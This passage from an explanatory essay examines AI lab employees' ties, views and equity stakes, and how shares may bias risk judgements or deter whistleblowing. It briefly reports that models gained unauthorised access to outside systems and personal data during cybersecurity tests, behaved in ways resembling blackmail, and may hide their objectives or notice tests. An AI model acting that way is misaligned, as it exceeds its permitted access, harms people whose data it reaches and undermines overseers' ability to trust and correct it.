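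These communities have had ties to the labs since the labs' early years. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis now run Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined its staff in 2025. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees donated to the same candidates as staff of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and other organisations in this network. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main donor.

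These ties don't extend to the whole workforce. The donations Transformer counted came from roughly 70 people at Anthropic, and giving to a candidate doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Most new recruits are also unlikely to come from this world. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in March 2026, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%.

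Members of these communities also disagree about the labs. Some joined them to make AI safer from the inside, while Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build superhuman AI with current methods and wants governments to stop it. A researcher who reads LessWrong therefore probably worries about AI, but may or may not think Anthropic should exist.

### How the builders' views compare with the public's

The standard comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States.

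| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ greatly on AI's benefits but very little on trust in companies. These experts are not lab staff, however, and many work at universities. Pew found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies, against 39% of experts at private companies. Lab employees are probably closer to the private-company experts, and their trust in companies would then differ more from the public's than the table suggests. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect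 on the country, so a mostly male lab may be more optimistic than a gender-balanced one.

The survey is also more than two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Public opinion is similar. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

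The closest thing to a survey of lab staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition signed by 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the petition is milder than what most of the public says it wants. Even if every signatory were among the 20,900 people in Zeki's data, they would make up less than 6% of that group. Those who didn't sign may disagree, or may not want their names on a public list.

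The statement also leaves out jobs, one of the public's main worries, though it does warn that AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

### One shared view, or warnings that travel

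Closeness could be bad for safety if it leads people to make the same mistakes. Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. If n people each make an estimate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For the 1,171 signatories, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces this to about 10. Nobody has measured ρ for lab staff, but people who read the same posts and have worked for the same managers probably don't have a correlation near zero. The formula applies equally to a thousand employees who agree that AI will go well.

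There is some evidence that researchers at the labs share an outlook. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in protest in September 2026. According to The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said researchers at the labs increasingly talk of "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that Anthropic believes it must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. This is one person's account, and he had just resigned when he gave it.

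According to the petition, companies face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. This is a softer form of the belief that no lab can slow down alone, which also suits shareholders. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate the problem and should just slow down, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story also reports that OpenAI had held back a more powerful model, so a lab can evidently show some restraint alone, at least for a while.

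Shared evidence can also produce agreement, and some people outside the labs still hold these views. Coxon left the industry and still thinks AI could kill everyone. Irving now works at a nonprofit, and neither has an obvious financial reason to keep saying AI is dangerous. The belief that AI is dangerous therefore seems to depend less on working at a lab than the belief that racing is the responsible response.

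One argument that closeness helps safety is that warnings spread quickly between companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that earlier resignations had not drawn such support from key staff still at the company. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported that OpenAI's leaders had issued similar warnings only days before. In a video described by The Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before joining DeepMind in London, estimated the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Hubinger and Nanda gave similar estimates despite working 5,000 miles apart, so personal ties may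 matter more here than living in the same city.

Safety practices have also spread between labs. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and DeepMind did so the following May. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Having former colleagues at other labs surely made this easier, but governments were also pressing companies for such policies in 2023, so personal ties don't fully explain the spread. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed open letters at key moments in their companies' dealings with the government. Staff in three unconnected industries would be unlikely to organise this.

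Job moves can also make one lab more cautious and another less so, even if nobody changes their mind. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 after saying that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. If the people most worried about safety tend to make the same move, Anthropic becomes more careful and OpenAI less so. Coxon's comparison is consistent with this. He said many OpenAI employees had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well. The eight-to-one flow of engineers toward Anthropic is consistent with it too, but those figures don't show why anyone moved, and Anthropic's shares also gave engineers a strong financial reason to go.

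The same people take technical knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher who brings a safety test to a new employer may also bring a cheaper way to train models, and when rival labs catch up with each other faster, they have less time for testing.

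## Does owning shares change how staff judge risk?

When a lab takes extra time for testing, its employees bear a little of the cost through their shares. If an employee's shares are worth S and a safety decision would cut the company's value by a fraction d, the decision costs her

S × d

Suppose an employee holds $10 million in Anthropic shares, roughly what Hill estimates the median employee held when the company listed. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 5%, she would lose $500,000.

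But hardly anyone at a company of 5,300 people decides alone whether to release a model. The expected cost of arguing for the delay also depends on p, the chance that her argument changes the outcome:

p × S × d

If p is 1%, speaking up for the delay costs her $5,000 on average, which someone with $10 million would barely notice. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p and for the average Anthropic stake of about $44 million.

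| Chance that her view decides the matter | Expected cost with $10 million in shares | Expected cost with $44 million in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | $2,200 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $22,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $220,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $1,100,000 |

The direct incentive is therefore weak for most staff, strong for the few who run the tests or approve releases, and strongest for founders. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's net worth is above $25 billion. A 5% fall in the share price would cost him about $1.25 billion, or $250 million counting only the fifth of his shares that he has not pledged to give away. These figures overstate the loss if the price recovers before the owner sells, as it might after a short delay.

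An employee with little reason to argue dishonestly may still have a strong reason to hope the model is safe, because then the lab can release it and she keeps her $500,000 without anyone getting hurt. That hope doesn't weaken when p, the chance that her view decides the outcome, is small. A small p also means that being wrong makes almost no difference to what happens to her. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument about voters in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007): one vote hardly ever decides an election, so people can believe what they like with little consequence for themselves. If thousands of employees each lean slightly towards "safe enough", together they may change the company's decision even though none of them could have changed it alone.

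### Evidence that stakes bias honest judgement

Psychologists call this leaning a self-serving bias, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students a case about a motorcycle accident in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to be plaintiff or defendant and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess.

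The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs given no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants'. The students differed only in their randomly assigned roles, and they had a reason to guess accurately, so most of them probably believed their own guesses.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the first group. Warning people about the bias had not helped in earlier experiments. According to Babcock and colleagues, people who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An employee who knows that her shares might sway her may therefore be no better protected than one who has never thought about it.

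*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Students who learned their role only after reading the case file disagreed much less than those who learned it beforehand. Lab staff are more like the second group, because they usually own their shares before they see any test results. The paper also reviews real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side tended to compare its district with others that suited its argument. A lab can similarly choose which tests to run and which older model to compare a new one with.

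A safety tester is more like an auditor than a plaintiff, because her job is to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied people in a similar position in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants' private estimates favoured the side they were connected with, even when the researchers paid them to be objective.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied people with far more at stake, looking at the home purchases of managers whose firms packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. If these managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold their own houses or put off buying. On average they did neither. They seem to have believed in the market their pay depended on, but the study can't show that the pay caused the belief, since optimists may have chosen the job.

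Medical researchers have compared thousands of product tests with and without a financial interest behind them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews 75 papers on drug and device studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable overall, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low.

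The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of method, and they more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that people in the trial did not know who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers inferred a bias that standard checks miss, which could come from comparing a product with a weak rival treatment or summarizing the results too favorably. Companies may also prefer to sponsor studies of products they expect to do well, which would produce part of the same pattern without distorting any single study.

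Cochrane had only four papers on harms, the part closest to AI safety testing. Their combined estimate was so imprecise that sponsorship could have made reassuring results anywhere from a third less common to nearly three times as common.

These findings apply to AI labs in some respects. Safety evidence is often ambiguous enough to be read selectively. For example, a tester may have to decide whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it had noticed the test. Like drug companies, labs also test their own products and write the summaries. The bias in the mock lawsuit was visible because the two sides leaned in opposite directions. But when everyone judging a risk owns the same shares, they may all lean the same way and see no disagreement.

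The size of the effect doesn't carry over to lab staff. The students spent half an hour negotiating a case they knew only from a file, while lab testers work on their subject for years, and many chose it because AI frightens them. Written thresholds for dangerous abilities, where a lab has them, also leave less room for interpretation than a guess about a judge's decision. The experiments don't show how bias grows with the stake, so nobody can use the behaviour of students playing for course marks to calculate the bias of someone with $44 million. Cochrane measured who paid for a study, not whether the researchers owned shares in the sponsor.

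### Could shares make staff more careful?

Shareholders also lose money when a company fails. If a bad release ruined the lab, the employee with $10 million would lose all of it, twenty times the cost of the delay. Let q be the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of ruin. She gains from the delay when

q × S > d × S, which means q > d

If d is 5%, she should want the delay when it lowers the chance of ruin by more than five percentage points. S cancels out because a bigger holding raises the sums on both sides in proportion, so on this simple account it makes her neither bolder nor more careful.

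The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it counts only the harm to the company. Suppose the lab is worth $1 trillion and the disaster would also do $19 trillion of damage to everyone else. The delay costs shareholders $50 billion. For the world as a whole, the delay is worth that cost once q is above

$50 billion / $20 trillion = 0.25%

If the delay lowers the chance of disaster by 1%, releasing the model without waiting is better for shareholders but worse for the world. Delays can also hurt outsiders, such as by holding back a useful medical tool. If waiting caused customers and patients to lose another $50 billion, the risk reduction needed to justify the delay for the world would rise to 0.5%, still a tenth of what shareholders would need.

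Lawsuits could make the company pay for some of the harm it causes others. But courts can't collect more than the company and its insurers have, and they generally can't take shareholders' other savings. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Investors have little reason to mark shares down for the risk of human extinction, the most extreme case, because nobody would be left to profit from having sold in time. Lab staff have a strong reason to avoid extinction whether or not they own shares, since they and their families would die too. Owning shares therefore adds almost nothing to their caution about extinction, but it still makes every delay cost them money.

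Smaller accidents could teach shareholders to be careful if those accidents lowered the share price. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic disclosed before its listing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Investors still paid $83 a share in a record sale, though they might have paid more without the incidents.

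### Rich enough not to care

Staff with this much money might also be indifferent to losing some of it. An employee who goes from $10 million to $9.5 million doesn't have to change how she lives. How much this helps depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Economists often use the logarithm of wealth, W, as a rough measure of well-being, and on that measure a 5% loss hurts equally at every level:

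ln(0.95 × W) − ln(W) = ln(0.95) ≈ −0.05

As an employee's shares gain value, she becomes more indifferent to a given percentage fall in their price only if each dollar's value to her drops faster than her holdings grow. That is plausible for someone who already has everything she wants to buy. It is less plausible for someone who compares herself with richer colleagues or plans to give her shares away. If she has promised them to a malaria charity, a fall in the price means fewer lives saved, and she may mind that more than if the money were for a second house.

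The mock lawsuit raises a more serious doubt, because its students were biased even though they were playing for small rewards, often points towards a course grade. Being on one side was evidently enough to bias them. An employee who doesn't care about another million may still want her employer to turn out to be right. That could make her less likely to conclude that a model is dangerous, even if her wealth might make it easier to resign or speak out once she did.

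### Hiring for the mission

Labs could avoid some of the problem by hiring people who care more about safety than money, as Anthropic tries to do. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* that one candidate recalled being asked in the company's culture interview how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could affect revenue. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, mention it as early as 2025.

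Anthropic's culture interview appears to have a real effect on who gets hired. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the interviewer can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round. It also reports that well-argued criticism of Anthropic counts strongly in a candidate's favour, which is sensible to reward if the worry is that staff will believe whatever suits the company.

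Candidates can learn the answers to such questions, which weakens them as a test. One person wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. Other candidates can read that post and answer differently. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and an interview coach told Bloomberg that this made sense for a salary $200,000 higher.

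Suppose half of all applicants put the mission first and all of them pass the interview, while 60% of the others pass because they were coached to give the expected answer. Then 50 of every 80 people who pass, or about 63%, put the mission first, which is not much higher than the 50% among all applicants.

Amodei seems to share the concern. According to one of Mills's sources, he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. They joined a much richer company than the early staff did. An engineer who came in 2021 took shares in an unproven startup, so her choice is better evidence of her motives than the same choice would be in 2026. She is also more likely than a recent hire to have $100 million at stake now.

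Money that the company gave up would be better evidence of commitment. According to Fore, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The company lost government contracts because it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. But Mills points out that these choices may not have reduced revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app rose to the top of the American app store charts. A reputation for safety also attracts staff. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, in the hope that rivals will copy those practices.

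Even if a lab screened perfectly for motive, owning shares could still bias how its staff judge risk. Someone who joins Anthropic because she thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead has both a moral and a financial reason to hope that its models pass their tests, and both push her towards believing that they do. Amodei wrote in the same post that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise may be sincere, but a large financial stake could bias the belief it depends on.

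### OpenAI's founders in court

Public statements of motive are easy to doubt, but some private ones came out in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the charity he had helped found. His lawyers obtained the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. In August 2017, while the founders were discussing whether to add a for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Local News Matters, he and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, had proposed a structure that would have given each of them 11% and Musk a bare majority, but the founders never adopted it.

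Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified at the trial in May 2026 that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the journal to argue that greed had come before the mission. OpenAI's founding documents helped his argument because, according to The Information, they said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that Brockman testified that his financial interests came second to the mission and still do.

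OpenAI published longer passages from Brockman's notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Musk had quoted them selectively. In November 2017 Brockman preferred a for-profit company but ranked a well-funded nonprofit second, ahead of quitting. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Musk himself demanded majority equity and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*, the company acknowledged that the journal was real, but its reply did not address the line about $1 billion.

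The court did not decide who was right about the founders' motives. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

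The journal is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while he helped to choose OpenAI's structure, but much weaker evidence that this decided the choice. The founders also believed they needed billions of dollars that no charity could raise, which favoured the same structure. Brockman may not have known how much each reason counted. The entries concern ownership and control, so they are little evidence of how he judged the dangers of AI. His stake as a founder is also hundreds of times larger than a typical employee's, so his thinking may not be typical of staff.

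### How Anthropic described risk to investors

Anthropic had to describe AI's dangers to the people buying its shares, which makes its prospectus a rarer kind of evidence. Readers disagree about how honest it is. Mills called it "unusually candid". Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and wrote that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also admitted that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Nolan adds that Anthropic expects it may get worse at measuring whether its models pursue the goals their makers intend, because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives.

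Mowshowitz thought the same document played the danger down. He objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary technical problem. Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A reader who took that estimate seriously would expect it to dominate any description of the business.

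Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic had counted harms only where they might become costs to the company. The filing mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. It listed Anthropic's public statements about AI's dangers as a financial risk because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else.

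American securities law explains much of this. Companies must tell investors in a prospectus about risks to their investment, and investors can sue if a company hides one. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every danger they can think of, so the length is a poor measure of sincerity. The law also explains why the prospectus describes harms as costs to shareholders. It is a weaker explanation for Mowshowitz's point about tone, because no rule made Anthropic write about extinction briefly. But executives and lawyers usually control the wording of a prospectus, so even a slanted one would be weak evidence of what the company's safety researchers believe.

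### A comparison that would settle more

None of this evidence compares the judgements of lab staff who own shares with those of similar staff who don't, and it is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison. The nearest substitute is Pew's survey, in which AI experts at private companies trusted companies more than university experts did. But people who trust companies are more likely to join one, and Pew did not ask who owned shares.

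A better test would use the wealth gap between colleagues hired a year apart. A researcher could give pairs of safety testers at Anthropic, one much richer than the other, the same test results with the model's name removed, and ask how dangerous the model is and whether the lab should release it. If the richer testers were consistently more relaxed about models they believed to be Anthropic's, but not about models they believed to be a rival's, their shares would be a likely reason. Early employees may also feel more loyal to the company, so the study would need to compare people with similar starting dates but different grants, and Anthropic has the records to do this.

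## Does the money make it harder to warn the public or resign?

A tester who resigns because she has concluded that a model is dangerous forfeits her unvested shares. If she also criticises her employer in public, she may be sued and may find that no other lab will hire her. Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI could also lose equity they had already earned if they spoke out.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

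At the time, OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which were claims on future profits and worked much like shares. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees received a contract giving up legal claims against the company. Its non-disparagement clause barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and its nondisclosure clause was so broad that admitting the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, Piper wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024).

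Employees had little time to consider the exit papers. They had to sign within 60 days, or within seven in two cases Piper examined. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from tender offers, which were almost the only way to sell their units. It could therefore put pressure on them without cancelling the units.

Business Insider quoted a Californian employment lawyer who called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Altman apologised and said, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents in April 2023 that gave OpenAI these powers, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read them closely. It matters little that OpenAI never carried out the threat,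 because a threat can work without being carried out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Losing it would have left them about $350,000. Refusing kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

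The company backed down within a week of the first Vox report. On May 23 it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, except where both sides had made that promise. In June it said that former staff could sell in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

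So Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused. The same threat would be much more powerful now. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026. A $2 million stake held throughout would have grown to as much as $29 million, before dilution from new shares.

### The Right to Warn letter and the labs' policies

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels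 had failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's equity, so its staff either did not trust the promise or feared for their jobs and reputations.

William Saunders, another signatory, had resigned from OpenAI's safety team that February. When someone asked him why, he replied "no comment". After OpenAI released its former staff, he signed the letter under his own name and later testified to the Senate about the company's safety practices. This timing is consistent with the agreement having kept him quiet, although he may also have become more willing to talk as others came forward.

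OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. A year later, Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that they had whistleblowing policies but did not publish them (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

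The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored the policies out of 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had different weaknesses. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find but 3 for the range of people it protects, while Anthropic got 0 and 10 on the same measures. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company with a good policy may still punish people who use it.

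### Evidence from corporate fraud

Researchers have studied whistleblowing much more closely in corporate fraud than in AI. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the American stock market regulator, the SEC (7%). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important responsibilities.

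Financial rewards also made a difference. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs from other industries in other ways.

Pay in shares may work in the opposite direction. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options granted to ordinary employees at 663 companies whose shareholders had sued them over false accounts. While the misreporting went undiscovered, these companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares, against 1.62% at comparison companies. Misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Fortune (2017) reported a 14% increase in grants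 during misreporting, presumably against a different baseline.

Call and colleagues concluded that managers use options to discourage employees from reporting misconduct. Options suit this purpose because false accounts hold up the share price, and exposing them could make the options worthless. But a company with false accounts may also grant more options because it is short of cash or growing fast. In his published reply, Richard Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for more research. The sample also leaves out any company that was never sued because it kept its staff silent.

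Later work does not settle the matter. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) attributed its results to closer scrutiny of company accounts when ordinary staff receive large equity grants. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* gives a reason to expect more whistleblowing from shareholders, who gain in the long run if someone stops a fraud early. It also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that stock that could be sold freely made whistleblowing less likely.

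Only part of this applies to AI labs. Labs grant equity mainly to recruit and keep people, and there is no evidence that any lab has raised its grants to hide a danger. But holding equity may still discourage warnings. An employee who expects her warning to lower the share price has a reason not to give it, even if her employer didn't grant the shares to keep her quiet.

Fraud is also illegal, and an employee can often prove it with a document. A lab may break no law by training a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and two honest testers may disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 0.1%. A tester who says nothing may therefore just be unsure, unlike an accountant who knows the books are false. Because this uncertainty makes silence easier to excuse, owning shares could do more to keep employees quiet at a lab than at a fraudulent company, but the effect would also be harder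 to detect.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. The Institute for Law & AI calls California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for frontier lab staff, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no illegal conduct.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, fills a small part of this gap. It protects staff who report that a lab has violated the law or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger. The law defines such a danger as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It forbids contracts that prevent these reports. It also requires labs with revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

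But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may get no protection from the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Congress could also weaken the act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

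European law goes further in some respects. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an unsafe practice is more likely to be illegal there. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the act. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for instance if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for lab staff. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but she would probably struggle to enforce European protections if her Californian employer then fired her.

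The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager with power to act, and no contract could waive their rights. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still before Congress in August.

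Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. An employer could defend itself by calling almost any response "appropriate". The bill wouldn't protect people who go to the press. It also leaves out many outside evaluators, who work for their own organisations rather than the lab whose models they test.

The bill's most relevant gap is that it does not mention shares, and courts have not settled how to treat unvested ones. An employee who wins her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation for other damage. Suppose a lab fires someone on a salary of $300,000, and she wins a year later. Double back pay, counting salary alone, would be $600,000. Anthropic's unvested restricted stock units were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, or $16 million per employee. If she had held that much and the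 court did not restore it, the back pay would cover less than 4% of what she lost.

Wealth does not remove the risk of losing immigration status. Many lab employees are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Someone with $10 million can live without a salary but may still have to leave the country if she loses her job. Gitau and colleagues note that the bill offers no protection against this.

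### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including those who report it to a manager. Google and Meta employees have had this protection for years, and OpenAI's will get it if the company lists.

Some securities rules already applied to private labs. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report suspected violations of securities law to the SEC, which also pays rewards to some of them. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies, listed or private, from obstructing such reports. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had done this.

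After a lab goes public, more of what it says about safety becomes a statement to investors. If Anthropic told shareholders that a model had passed a test and an employee knew it had failed, she could report possible securities fraud, even if selling the model broke no safety law. But securities law would probably not help an employee who warns that Anthropic's models may advance faster than its safety measures, because the prospectus already discloses that risk.

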